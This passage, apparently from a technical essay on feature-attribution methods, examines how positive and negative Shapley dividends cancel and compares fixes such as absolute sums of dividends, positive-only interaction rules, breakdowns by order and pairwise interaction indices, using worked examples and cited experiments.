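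Mohammadi's results give a partial answer for one kind of question. The counts for "only" cover four models and the eight flight questions with unequal prices, and Mohammadi repeated the experiment with "as much as" before the higher price. This gives 64 games, each with 1,024 marginal effects of the added phrase. In 59 of them, the phrase raised the log-odds of "A" in some wordings and lowered them in others. Four of the five exceptions come from Qwen, whose smaller effects Mohammadi counted as zero. In 19 games, the phrase raised the log-odds in at least a quarter of the wordings and lowered them in at least another quarter.

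Near-zero scores were less common. In eight of the 64 games, the phrase had a Shapley score of 0.04 or less in magnitude.

| Model and phrase | Type of question | Alone effect | Shapley score | Banzhaf score | Wordings lowered | Wordings raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, "only" | Trade-off | 0.38 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 429 | 347 |
| Muse Glimmer, "only" | Trade-off | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 296 | 392 |
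| Muse Glimmer, "as much as" | Trade-off | −0.13 | −0.0007 | 0.04 | 261 | 419 |
| Gemma 4 31B, "only" | One flight better | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 543 | 467 |
| Gemma 4 31B, "only" | One flight better | 0.25 | 0.0015 | 0.02 | 441 | 569 |
| Gemma 4 31B, "only" | One flight better | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.02 | 564 | 443 |
| Gemma 4 12B, "as much as" | One flight better | 0.31 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 590 | 417 |
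| Qwen 3.8 27B, "as much as" | One flight better | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 358 | 239 |

Each of the eight phrases changed the log-odds in more than 200 wordings, raising them in some and lowering them in others, so none of them is a null feature, even when its score is near zero.

The effects don't always matter in practice. In the last five rows, one flight is clearly better, and each model picks it by a wide margin with the original wording. Gemma 4 31B's margin is at least 24 in log-odds, so a shift of 0.25 makes no practical difference to its choice. The first three rows come from the 16 games in which one flight is cheaper and the other faster. The phrase scores near zero in three of those games, all with Muse Glimmer. One of the three is the case in which "only" changed the model's more likely answer.

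We shouldn't treat three in sixteen as a general rate. The games come from a single question template and two phrases, and Mohammadi's counts give the direction of each effect but not its size. These results are good evidence that effects often change sign in these language models, but weaker evidence of how often the changes balance closely enough to hide an important feature. None of the 64 scores is exactly zero. Huang and Marques-Silva likewise found no relevant features with scores of exactly zero in their six trained classifiers, although about 1% of the scores in their search of small Boolean functions were exact zeros for relevant features.

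## Adding up the sizes of the dividends instead of their signed values

When an important feature scores near zero, its positive and negative dividends have cancelled out. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023) propose adding the absolute values of the dividends instead.

### The absolute sum

Analysts who want one importance figure per feature usually calculate its Shapley score for every row of a dataset, ignore the signs and take the mean. A positive score in one row then can't offset a negative score in another, but the dividends within each row have already cancelled. Hiabu and colleagues take absolute values one step earlier:

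Absolute sum(i) = Σ |m(S)|/|S|, summed over all S that contain i.

They then average this over the rows. Their reason is that contributions to the usual measure "can cancel each other out, which may not be desirable".

Hiabu and colleagues use the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.3. The baseline is the model's average output over the data, 0.6. At the input (1, −0.7), the coalition values are v({1}) = 0.4, v({2}) = −1.3 and v({1,2}) = −1.7, so the dividends are 0.4, −1.3 and −0.8. Feature 1 has a Shapley score of 0.4 − 0.8/2 = 0, although it raises the output by 0.4 alone and lowers it by 0.4 when feature 2 is present. Its absolute sum is 0.4 + 0.8/2 = 0.8. Hiabu and colleagues expect the objection that a plot of the scores over all rows would show that feature 1 matters, and they answer that such a plot doesn't correct the misleading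 score at this input.

In two-input exclusive-or with a baseline of zeros, each feature has an absolute sum of 1 + 2/2 = 2. The selecting feature, which scores zero under every semivalue, has an absolute sum of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

If a feature's absolute sum is zero, every dividend that involves the feature is zero. Its marginal effects are sums of those dividends, so they are zero too, and the feature is null. The absolute sum also bounds the size of the feature's marginal effects. No marginal effect exceeds the total size of the feature's dividends, and with n features that total is at most n times the absolute sum, because the feature's share of each dividend is at least 1/n. With ten features, an absolute sum of 0.01 therefore rules out any marginal effect above 0.1.

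The absolute sum isn't linear, since a feature's value for the sum of two models can be smaller than its values for the two models added together. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that linearity is what makes Shapley scores unreliable. It proves that, with three or more features, two games with the same Shapley scores can differ in which ranking of the features restores the output fastest. The paper's own nonlinear methods approximate the coalition values by a constant plus one coefficient per feature, chosen, for example, to minimize the largest error. For exclusive-or, the best such approximation is still the constant 1/2 with both coefficients at zero, so giving up linearity is not enough by itself to detect the features. The absolute sum detects them because it removes the signs of the dividends before adding them.

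The measure needs every dividend, and the number of dividends doubles with each additional feature. Hiabu and colleagues calculate them exactly for ensembles of decision trees. Each tree uses only a few features, so it creates no high-order dividends. In their model of bike rentals, the indicator for working days had no effect of its own but interacted in pairs with other features, mainly the hour of the day. They acknowledge that no theoretical principle yet justifies their importance measure and that finding one will take more research.

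### Positive and negative shares as a pair

We can't tell from the absolute sum whether a feature's dividends raise or lower the output, and the absolute sums of all the features no longer add up to the output change. Adding the positive and negative shares separately avoids both problems. The two totals sum to the Shapley score, and subtracting the negative total from the positive one gives the absolute sum.

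| Model, at all ones with a zero baseline | Positive share | Negative share | Shapley score | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, feature 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Exclusive-or, either feature | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Selector, selecting feature | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Or" of two copies, either copy | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2x₁x₂ − x₁x₃, feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) draw these shares as bars in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. In one of their examples, feature 3 has an effect of 0.2 on its own, an interaction of 0.1 with feature 2 and an interaction of −0.1 with feature 4. Its score is 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.2, the same as without the interactions, but the chart shows the two interaction shares as extra bars. The shapiq package includes this type of chart. Bordt and von Luxburg warn that the chart generally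 doesn't show which features interact with each other.

A negative share also doesn't prove that the feature ever lowers the output, as redundant features show. The last two models in the table have the same pair of shares, but feature 1 lowers the output only in the last one, by 1 when only feature 3 is present.

### A rule that keeps only positive interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, also remove signs before adding, but they don't work with dividends. Their building block is the second difference, which measures how much the presence of feature j changes the marginal effect of feature i:

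I_ij(T) = [v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {j})] − [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)].

They first rewrite the Shapley score in these terms. Suppose that features 2, 3 and 4 arrive before feature 1. The marginal effect of feature 1 is then its alone effect, plus the change in its effect when 2 arrives, plus the further change when 3 joins 2, plus the further change when 4 joins both. Averaging over all orders of arrival gives

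Shapley(i) = v({i}) + Σ I_ij(T) / [n · C(n − 1, |T|)],

summed over every other feature j and every coalition T without i and j. The weight is the probability that the members of T arrive first and j arrives next.

In a convex game, a feature's marginal effect never shrinks as the coalition grows. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex exactly when all its second differences are zero or positive. They consider the Shapley score reasonable for convex games. In other games, they argue, efficiency requires the scores to add up to a fixed total, and negative second differences then lower the scores of features that could raise the output. Their rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions, replaces every negative second difference with zero and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, so it gives the Shapley score in a convex game.

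Their main example is

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Feature 8 can raise the output by 7 and feature 4 by only 4, yet their Shapley scores are 2.5 and 3.25. Feature 8 shares the first 6 units of its group's output with three near-duplicates and receives only the last unit alone. Feature 4 shares 1 unit and receives 3 alone. The new rule gives 7 and 4.

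In this model every second difference is zero or negative, so the rule discards them all and leaves only the alone effects. The eight scores add up to 32, although the output changes by 11. Whether scores of 7 and 4 give the better ranking depends on the question being asked. Removing feature 8 from the full input lowers the output by only 1, while removing feature 4 lowers it by 3.

Saturation has the same effect as redundancy. Chang and colleagues use the function 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄), where σ is the sigmoid, which levels off for large inputs. Feature 1 or feature 2 alone brings the first term close to its maximum. Feature 1 therefore has a Shapley score of 2.51, below feature 3's 3.73. Under the new rule, feature 1 scores 4.99 and feature 3 scores 3.81.

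### Second differences are not dividends

For two features, the second difference on the empty coalition equals the pair's dividend. On larger coalitions, it is a sum of dividends:

I_ij(T) = Σ m(R ∪ {i, j}), summed over all R ⊆ T.

For example, I₁₂({3}) = m({1,2}) + m({1,2,3}). If these two dividends have opposite signs, they offset each other before the rule is applied. Adding up positive second differences therefore gives a different result from adding up positive dividends. In three-input parity, each feature scores 5/3 with second differences and 7/3 with dividends.

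With a baseline of zeros, the rule reveals the features in the two standard cases. It gives each exclusive-or feature a score of 1, which is the effect it has alone, and gives the selecting feature 1/2.

With an average baseline, the rule does worse than the Shapley score on exclusive-or. At (1, 1) with balanced data, each feature's Shapley score of −1/4 comes entirely from the joint term of −1/2. The rule discards this term and gives both features 0, although each lowers the output by 1/2 when the other is present.

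Chang and colleagues could reply that their rule is meant to find features that raise the output, and neither feature does so here. They state that a score of zero reflects an inability to enhance the output, "strictly speaking" in games where no feature has an effect on its own, as is the case here. But in many models, we have no reason to care more about increases than about decreases. In a two-class classifier, for example, evidence against one class is evidence for the other.

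Cancellation can return when we explain the opposite class. Let the output be 1 when the two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. At (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each feature has an alone effect of −1, and the second difference is +2. The rule keeps the full second difference, so each feature scores −1 + 2/2 = 0. The game is convex, so the Shapley score is also 0. The rule gives each feature 1 when we explain "different" and 0 when we explain "equal", although the two outputs contain the same information.

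### Experiments with images and film reviews

Chang and colleagues tested the rule on two image classifiers, VGG19 and ResNet50, and on a BERT language model that judges whether a film review is positive. They divided each image into 400 patches and treated each patch as a feature. Measuring second differences directly takes about n times as many model runs as measuring marginal effects, so they estimated a patch's marginal effect from the slope of the model's output. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all patches. They sampled 100 orders of arrival for images and 300 for text.

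On VGG19, the estimated Shapley scores were spread over much of each image, while the positive-only scores were concentrated on parts such as a red panda's eyes, nose and front paws.

The ResNet50 experiments compared the rule with the paper's own Shapley estimate, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley scores from sampled coalitions. One test added patches in descending order of score until the predicted class probabilities almost matched those for the full image.

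| Method | Average number of patches needed, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Aggregated Positive Interactions | 203 |
| KernelSHAP | 272 |
| Estimated Shapley scores | 282 |
| Integrated Gradients | 343 |

The rule needed 28% fewer patches than the Shapley estimate from the same sampling method. This is good evidence that the rule ranks patches better for restoring a prediction, but weaker evidence that positive second differences are the reason. The rule also includes each patch's alone effect, and none of the other three methods ranks patches by that effect.

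Two further tests measured the output after adding the top 30% of patches and after removing the bottom 30%. KernelSHAP sometimes did better on these tests, and Chang and colleagues think errors in their slope approximation may be the reason.

For the film reviews, the 20% of tokens with the highest scores were highlighted. In a negative review, these were "hardly be" under the Shapley estimate and "can hardly be taken seriously on any level" under the new rule. The longer phrase is easier to understand, but this comparison rests on a few excerpts and on what looks sensible to a reader, and a model may not use the words that a person would.

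Chang and colleagues warn that discarding negative interactions could misrepresent a feature when a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression. They also tried shrinking negative second differences instead of removing them. A function that shrinks them strongly gave similar image maps, and a smoother one gave maps with less contrast. The method is also slow, taking about 55 seconds for every ten orders on one graphics processor, and the results for an image became stable after about 30 orders.

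### Large sums from small outputs

The absolute sum of dividends can be enormous even when the model's output barely changes. A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k coalition values, half with each sign. If the output stays between 0 and 1, the dividend can therefore be as large as 2^(k−1). Parity reaches this limit at every order. With ten inputs and a baseline of zeros, each feature's absolute sum is

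Σ C(9, k − 1) · 2^(k−1)/k, summed over k from 1 to 10, which equals (3^10 − 1)/20 = 2,952.4.

None of the ten parity inputs ever changes the output by more than 1. If we add an eleventh input that always raises the output by 100, its absolute sum is 100, so it ranks below all ten parity inputs.

Chang and colleagues' rule is much less prone to this problem. A second difference combines only four coalition values, so it can't exceed 2 when the output stays between 0 and 1. But in ten-input parity, their rule gives each feature a score of 5, which is still larger than any of that feature's effects.

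An average baseline can remove the inflation only if the data are close to balanced. The table shows ten-input parity evaluated at the all-ones input, where each background feature is independently 1 with probability p.

| p | Shapley score of each feature | Absolute sum of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,952.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.045 | 705.8 |
| 0.25 | −0.050 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.050 | 0.05 |

The Shapley score changes by only 0.05 over the whole range, while the absolute sum shrinks by a factor of 59,048. We can't interpret an absolute sum without knowing how the baseline affects it, and we can't compare absolute sums from different baselines.

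### Swapping the input and the baseline

The absolute sum also depends on the direction of the comparison, as redundant features show. For ten copies of one signal, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, every coalition has a dividend of +1 or −1, so each copy's absolute sum is (2^10 − 1)/10 = 102.3.

Swapping the input and baseline makes the input all zeros and the baseline all ones. The output then stays at 1 until every copy has changed to 0, when it falls to 0. The only dividend is −1, for the full group, so each copy's absolute sum is 0.1. The Shapley score changes only in sign, from 0.1 to −0.1.

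The absolute sum therefore differs by a factor of 1,023 between explaining why an alarm sounds and explaining why it is silent, even though both explanations use the same ten detectors and the same pair of inputs. The positive and negative shares also change greatly, from 51.2 and −51.1 to 0 and −0.1.

This happens because a dividend counts only when all the features in its set are present. Representing "all ten features are present" therefore takes one dividend, while representing "at least one of the ten is present" takes 1,023.

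### Combined "and" and "or" terms

A possible solution is to allow both "and" terms and "or" terms. An "and" term, like a dividend, adds its effect when all the features in a group are present, while an "or" term adds its effect when at least one is present. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that an "or" term is an "and" term with the input and baseline swapped.

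The ten copies then need just one "or" term, with an effect of 1. After the swap, they need one "and" term, with an effect of −1. Each copy's absolute sum is 0.1 both before and after the swap. The Shapley and Banzhaf scores don't change, because both rules divide an "or" term among its members exactly as they divide an "and" term, as Zheng and colleagues prove.

However, the same model can now have several descriptions with different absolute sums. Chen and colleagues give the example

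x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ or x₅),

where every feature is 0 or 1. We can keep the last part as an "or" term, or rewrite it as x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅. At all ones with a baseline of zeros, feature 4 has a Shapley score of 1 either way. Its absolute sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in the first description and 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 2 in the second.

The usual choice is the description with the smallest total magnitude. This makes the total independent of direction, since swapping the input and baseline turns every "and" term into an "or" term of the same size and vice versa. But when Chen and colleagues ran the minimization twice on the same BERT model and sentence, with different starting points, only 21% of the 100 largest terms were the same. They get more consistent terms by fitting several models at once and favouring the terms these models share. The description of one model then depends partly on which other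 models we include.

Using "and" and "or" terms together reduces inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Exclusive-or is an "or" term of 1 and an "and" term of −1, so each feature's absolute sum falls from 2 to 1. In ten-input parity, the dividend of all ten inputs is −512. This dividend is an alternating sum of coalition values. A term that omits any input contributes nothing to the sum, and a term for the full group contributes its size with a plus or minus sign. The two full-group terms must therefore have a total magnitude of at least 512, which gives each input an absolute sum of at least 51.2.

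Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, used combined terms to measure cancellation in trained networks. For each input, they added the signed values of the terms of each kind and order, then divided the total size of these sums by the total size of the individual terms. A ratio of 1 means nothing cancels within an order. The average ratio was 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image classifiers, so roughly 62% and 75% of the magnitude cancelled.

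Zhang and colleagues describe this as limited cancellation because their bound on the number of large terms only requires that the ratio not be extremely small. For someone who reads signed sums, the same amount of cancellation is large. But the ratio covers the whole network, including terms that have no feature in common, so we can't infer from it how often any one feature's score is close to zero.

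### Noise that no longer cancels

Outputs often contain small errors, for example because we estimate an averaged baseline from a sample of rows. Suppose each output has an independent error with variance s². A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, and the variances of their errors add up regardless of sign, as *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) shows. The dividend's error therefore has variance 2^k s², which gives a standard deviation of 32s at order ten. Chen and colleagues prove this variance formula for both "and" and "or" terms, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) also derives it.

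In a signed sum, most of these errors cancel. With ten features, the typical error of a Shapley score is only about 0.22s. If we take absolute values first, every error makes the sum larger. A feature with no effect then has an expected absolute sum of about 537s, assuming the errors are normally distributed. Chang and colleagues' rule also accumulates errors, because it keeps the positive ones and discards the negative ones, but the corresponding figure is only about 3.6s when we measure the second differences directly.

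The rounding in Mohammadi's ten-edit game corresponds to an s of about 0.018. If the rounding errors were independent, they alone would give an edit with negligible true dividends an absolute sum of about 10, more than ten times any edit's Shapley score.

Errors at different coalitions aren't always independent, but measurements show a similar pattern. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that when random noise disturbed a network's input, the variance of the dividends grew roughly exponentially with their order. Bordt and von Luxburg varied the number of data rows used to estimate each coalition value for a nearest-neighbour classifier. With 500 rows, their chart showed interactions of orders four and five that partly disappeared with 5,000 rows. Going from 5,000 rows to all 133,549 barely changed the chart, even though many small high-order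 terms were still imprecise at 5,000. The chart was more reliable than the individual terms because it showed their sums.

High-order and negative terms are also less reproducible between networks. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image classifier on separate halves of a dataset and checked which terms of the first also appeared in the second with the same sign. The terms that reappeared accounted for more than 70% of the total effect of single features, compared with about 33% at order six. The share was 42.7% for positive terms and 31.6% for negative ones. The remaining terms may be measurement errors or real differences between the networks, but an absolute sum counts them in full either way.

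Chen et al. and Zhang et al. limit the noise by allowing the terms to reproduce each output with an error of about 2% of the typical output change. In the networks Zhang et al. studied, the 100 largest terms alone reproduced almost all the variation in the outputs. The tolerance keeps small errors from creating large high-order terms, but it can also remove real effects smaller than the allowed error.

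## Breaking the score down by interaction order

Absolute sums show that terms have cancelled, but they can be far larger than any effect the feature has. A breakdown by order instead keeps the signs and adds dividends only within each order. A feature's Shapley score is A₁ + A₂/2 + A₃/3 + …, where the order total A_k is the signed sum of the feature's dividends of order k. The breakdown lists these terms separately.

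### By order and by coalition size

The table compares this breakdown with the feature's mean marginal effect on coalitions of each size, starting with the empty coalition. The Shapley score is the sum of the terms by order and also the average of the means by coalition size. All inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Terms by order | Mean effects by coalition size | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
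| Exclusive-or | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| Three-input parity | +1, −2, +4/3 | +1, −1, +1 | 1/3 |
| "Or" of three copies | +1, −1, +1/3 | +1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| Selector, selecting feature | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both breakdowns show that the exclusive-or features matter. They also distinguish parity from redundancy, even though the two have equal Shapley scores. For a Banzhaf score, we instead divide each order's total by 2^(order − 1).

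Neither breakdown reveals anything about the selecting feature, because its dividends of +1 and −1 cancel inside a single order total.

The two breakdowns contain the same information in different forms. The mean effect on coalitions of size s is

Σ A_k · C(s, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1), summed over k from 1 to s + 1,

where the fraction is the probability that a random coalition of size s contains the other k − 1 members of a given group. For parity at size one, this gives 1 − 4/2 = −1. We can also work backwards from the means to the order totals.

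The means by coalition size are easier to read because each is an average of actual marginal effects, so its magnitude can't exceed that of the largest effect. The terms by order can exceed it. With ten-input parity, the term for order seven is +768, while the means by coalition size alternate between +1 and −1. For ten copies of one signal, the terms by order range from −21 to +25.2, while the means are 1 followed by nine zeros. Swapping the input and the baseline only reverses the sequence of means and flips their sign, giving nine zeros followed by −1.

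These averages also need no extra computation when software estimates Shapley scores from random orders of arrival, because we only have to record how many features were already present when each one joined. But they are noisier than the score. In Mohammadi's word game, with 1,000 orders of 49 pieces, each piece joined at each position only about 20 times. If the effects vary about equally at every position, each average has a standard error about seven times that of the score. Grouping neighbouring sizes would reduce this error.

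Computing the terms for each order can also take little compute, since Heidari and Rabusseau's method already computes the order totals. On molecular data, the method's Shapley scores had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact scores after as few as 50 model runs. We can't assume the separate terms are as accurate, because errors in large terms of opposite sign can cancel in the score.

### Pairwise interaction scores

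We have to list the pairs separately to find the selecting feature's opposing terms. Its interaction is +1 with feature 2 and −1 with feature 3.

When a model has interactions among three or more features, a pairwise score also needs a rule for their dividends. The Shapley interaction index is the usual choice. It averages the pair's second difference, the amount by which one feature's presence changes the other's marginal effect, over all coalitions of the remaining features, and gives every coalition size the same total weight. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) describes an equivalent calculation, in which the two features are fused into one player and all the players arrive in random order. The index is then the average of the pair's second difference on the coalition that arrived before the fused player.

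A dividend m(S) enters this second difference only if the fused player arrives last among the members of S. Fusing the pair leaves |S| − 1 players, so the probability is 1/(|S| − 1) and

Index(i, j) = Σ m(S)/(|S| − 1), summed over all S that contain i and j.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, prove this relation in a slightly different form.

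Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, turned the index into SHAP interaction values. Each feature in a pair receives half the pair's index, and a feature's main effect is its Shapley score minus its interaction values. One of their models predicts a disease risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and a cough, and 0 for anyone else, with an average of 20. Each symptom alone raises the expected risk by 20, and the interaction between them adds another 20. Each symptom therefore has a main effect of 20, an interaction value of 10 and a Shapley score of 30.

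With three features, the pairwise index can itself cancel. In three-input parity, each pair has a dividend of −2 and also belongs to the triple, whose dividend is 4. The index is therefore

−2 + 4/2 = 0.

SHAP interaction values then show three main effects of 1/3 and no interactions, exactly as they would for a model that averages its three inputs. Lundberg and colleagues use a shortcut that takes half the difference between a feature's Shapley score with the other feature always present and its score with the other always absent. If feature 3 is absent, features 1 and 2 form an exclusive-or, and feature 1 scores 0. If feature 3 is present, the outputs are reversed, and feature 1 scores 0 again. Feature 1's positive and negative effects cancel within each score, so the difference between the scores is 0.

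Majority voting produces the same result. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the index is zero for every pair of voters, although no voter can win alone. Suppose a proposal needs q votes. If q − 2 others have voted yes, a second voter's support makes the first voter decisive, so the second difference is +1. If q − 1 others have voted yes, the first voter is decisive only without the second voter's support, so the second difference is −1. All other second differences are zero, and the index gives coalition sizes q − 2 and q − 1 equal weight, so the +1 and −1 terms cancel.

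The index can also exaggerate interactions. For example, a product of ten features raises the output by 1 only when all ten are present. Each pair has an index of 1/9, so the indices of the 45 pairs sum to 5. Each feature's main effect is then 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, although no feature has any effect on its own. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that such wrong signs occur because the index isn't efficient.

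An averaged baseline can reveal hidden interactions but make the main effects misleading. For three-input parity at (1, 1, 1) with balanced data, the only dividend is +1/2 for the triple. The SHAP interaction values are now 1/8 for each member of each pair, so the interactions are visible. But each main effect is 1/6 − 2/8 = −1/12, even though no feature has an effect on its own.

### Dividing larger groups among their pairs

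Dhamdhere and colleagues propose the Shapley-Taylor index as a replacement. Its order-two version gives each feature the effect it has alone, gives each pair its own dividend, and splits the dividend of every larger group equally among the pairs in that group. A triple contains three pairs, so for three-input parity each feature receives 1 and each pair receives −2 + 4/3 = −2/3. These scores sum to 3 − 2 = 1, which equals the change in output.

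The calculation again uses random orders of arrival. For each pair, we take the second difference on the set of features that arrive before both members. A group's dividend counts for a pair only if the pair's two features are the last in the group to arrive, and every pair in the group is equally likely to be last.

The index distinguishes three models that have identical SHAP interaction values at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros.

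| Model | SHAP main effect | SHAP interactions | Shapley-Taylor, each feature | Shapley-Taylor, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-input parity | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Three-voter majority | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Average of three inputs | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, derive the same pair scores from how one feature changes another's Shapley score. In parity, feature 1 scores 1 when it is the only feature in the game, 0 when the game includes one other feature and 1/3 when it includes both others. Adding the other two therefore changes its score by −2/3. The Shapley rule divides this change equally between them, so each receives −1/3, half the pair score.

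Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for both the Shapley-Taylor index and SHAP interaction values, a feature's Shapley score equals its individual term plus half of each of its pair scores. We can check whether a score near zero hides terms that cancel by reading the feature's row in a table of pairs. The row contains 0, +1/2 and −1/2 for the selecting feature, and 1 and −1 for an exclusive-or feature.

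But a whole row can be zero even if the feature matters. Take the model

f = x₁(x₂ − x₃)(x₄ − x₅)

with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. Feature 1 belongs to four triples, with dividends of +1 for {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5} and −1 for {1, 2, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. Each other feature shares one positive and one negative triple with feature 1, so every pairwise score of feature 1 is zero under both indices. Its alone effect is zero as well. Yet it raises the output by 1 when only features 2 and 4 are present and lowers it by 1 when only features 2 and 5 are present. The pairs listed separately catch the selector because its opposing terms belong to different pairs. Here the opposing terms cancel within each pair.

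Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried their index on trained models, including a random forest that predicted house prices from 13 features. In most of the influential pairs, the interaction had the opposite sign to the main effects. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the main effects were negative and the interactions positive. They think this happened because the features were correlated. Single and pair terms therefore partly offset each other in an ordinary trained model, but these results don't show that any important feature scored near zero.

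For a model that judged film reviews, they found an interaction that captured the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" and accounted for 0.778 of the total output change. Calculating the index exactly for all the words would have taken too long, so they used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words and examined only the interactions among those. This shortcut is sensible for finding some large interactions but poor for finding hidden features, because a word whose effects cancel in the initial scores may be left out of the interaction analysis.

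### From pairs to the full list

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg extend SHAP interaction values to larger groups of features. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group that receives a score. We write k for this size because n already stands for the number of features.

The calculation starts with ordinary Shapley scores at k = 1. Each increase in k adds the Shapley interaction index of every group of k features, then adjusts the scores of the smaller groups so that the total still equals the output change. Three-input parity gives these values:

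| Largest group scored | Each feature | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1/3 | – | – |
| k = 2 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
| k = 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

In the last step, the triple receives its dividend of 4. Each pair's value falls by half of that, from 0 to −2, and each feature's value rises by a sixth of it, from 1/3 to 1. The values now equal the model's dividends. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this always happens when k reaches the number of features, so opposite-sign terms don't cancel in full-order n-Shapley values.

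A smaller k is enough if the model has no dividends above order k. The selector has none above order two, so its values at k = 2 are exact. The same is true of any model that is a sum of single-feature and pairwise terms, provided the baseline doesn't introduce further interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that fixing the present features and averaging over the absent ones meets this condition.

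We rarely know the highest order of a trained model in advance, though, and stopping when the scores no longer change isn't safe. A change from one k to the next proves that the model has interactions, but the scores can also stay the same when it has them, as the table shows. An analyst who moved from k = 1 to k = 2 and saw the same three scores, with zeros for all the pairs, could easily conclude that parity was additive.

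Bordt and von Luxburg also summarize a model's interactions by their average order, weighting each dividend by its absolute size. They compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the most common label among similar examples, tended to be less accurate than an additive model without interactions but had a very high average order. Its rule is still easy to explain by showing the similar examples, so a model can have many large dividends and still be simple to explain in another way.

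### The cost of listing every dividend

With n features, each feature appears in 2^(n−1) dividends, which is 512 for ten features and 524,288 for twenty. For ten features, a breakdown by order or by coalition size needs only ten numbers per feature, as does a list of the feature's pairwise scores plus its own term.

High-order dividends are also hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a checkerboard function, a continuous version of parity. With uniformly distributed data as the baseline, its only dividend belongs to the full group of features that define the board. They estimated each coalition value using 100 to 1,000,000 rows. With enough rows, they could measure a three-feature interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-feature interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken too many rows. With too few rows, the estimates contained lower-order interactions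 that didn't exist.

The list is much more useful if only a few dividends are large. Zhang and colleagues counted the large "and" and "or" terms in language models, image classifiers and a network for three-dimensional shapes. Each input had nine or ten features, allowing about 1,000 or 2,000 terms, but on average only 10 to 79 were large, depending on the model. Many of the large terms recurred across inputs. A fixed list of 100 terms covered on average 83% of an input's large terms for photographs of people wearing glasses and 69% for three-dimensional shapes of motorbikes.

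A reader could check a list of this length to see whether a feature belongs to large terms of both signs. To find the terms, however, Zhang and colleagues needed the network's output for every masked version of an input. Sparsity makes the list easier to read but doesn't by itself make it quick to compute.

A shorter summary keeps two totals for each order, one for positive terms and one for negative terms. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates these totals for whole networks. If we apply the idea to the selecting feature and divide by the order, we get +1/2 and −1/2 at order two instead of a single 0. The totals show cancellation within an order, but computing them requires all the dividends, and they can become as inflated as an absolute sum.

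Cheng and colleagues tracked these totals during the training of several image classifiers and a small language model. Before overfitting, the networks mostly lost middle-order terms and kept low-order ones. Once they began to overfit, improving on the training data but not on new data, new positive and negative terms appeared, mainly at middle orders. A breakdown by order may therefore look quite different for two versions of one network. Since the totals cover all features together, they don't show whether the new positive and negative terms belonged to the same features.

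### Interaction strength in trained networks

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured pairwise interactions in a wider range of networks, including image classifiers, language models and networks for three-dimensional shapes and tabular data. They use "order" for the number of other features present when they measure a pair's second difference. We call this number the context size to distinguish it from the order of a dividend.

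The interaction strength at a given context size is an average over feature pairs and inputs. Each value in that average is the absolute value of a pair's mean second difference across contexts of that size.

The strength followed a U-shape in all the kinds of network they tested. It was high when fewer than about 10% or more than about 90% of the features were present, and much lower when about half were. The pattern appeared early in training, for example by the tenth pass through the data, and remained until the end. Deng and colleagues had already found it in 2021 in image classifiers and networks for tabular data.

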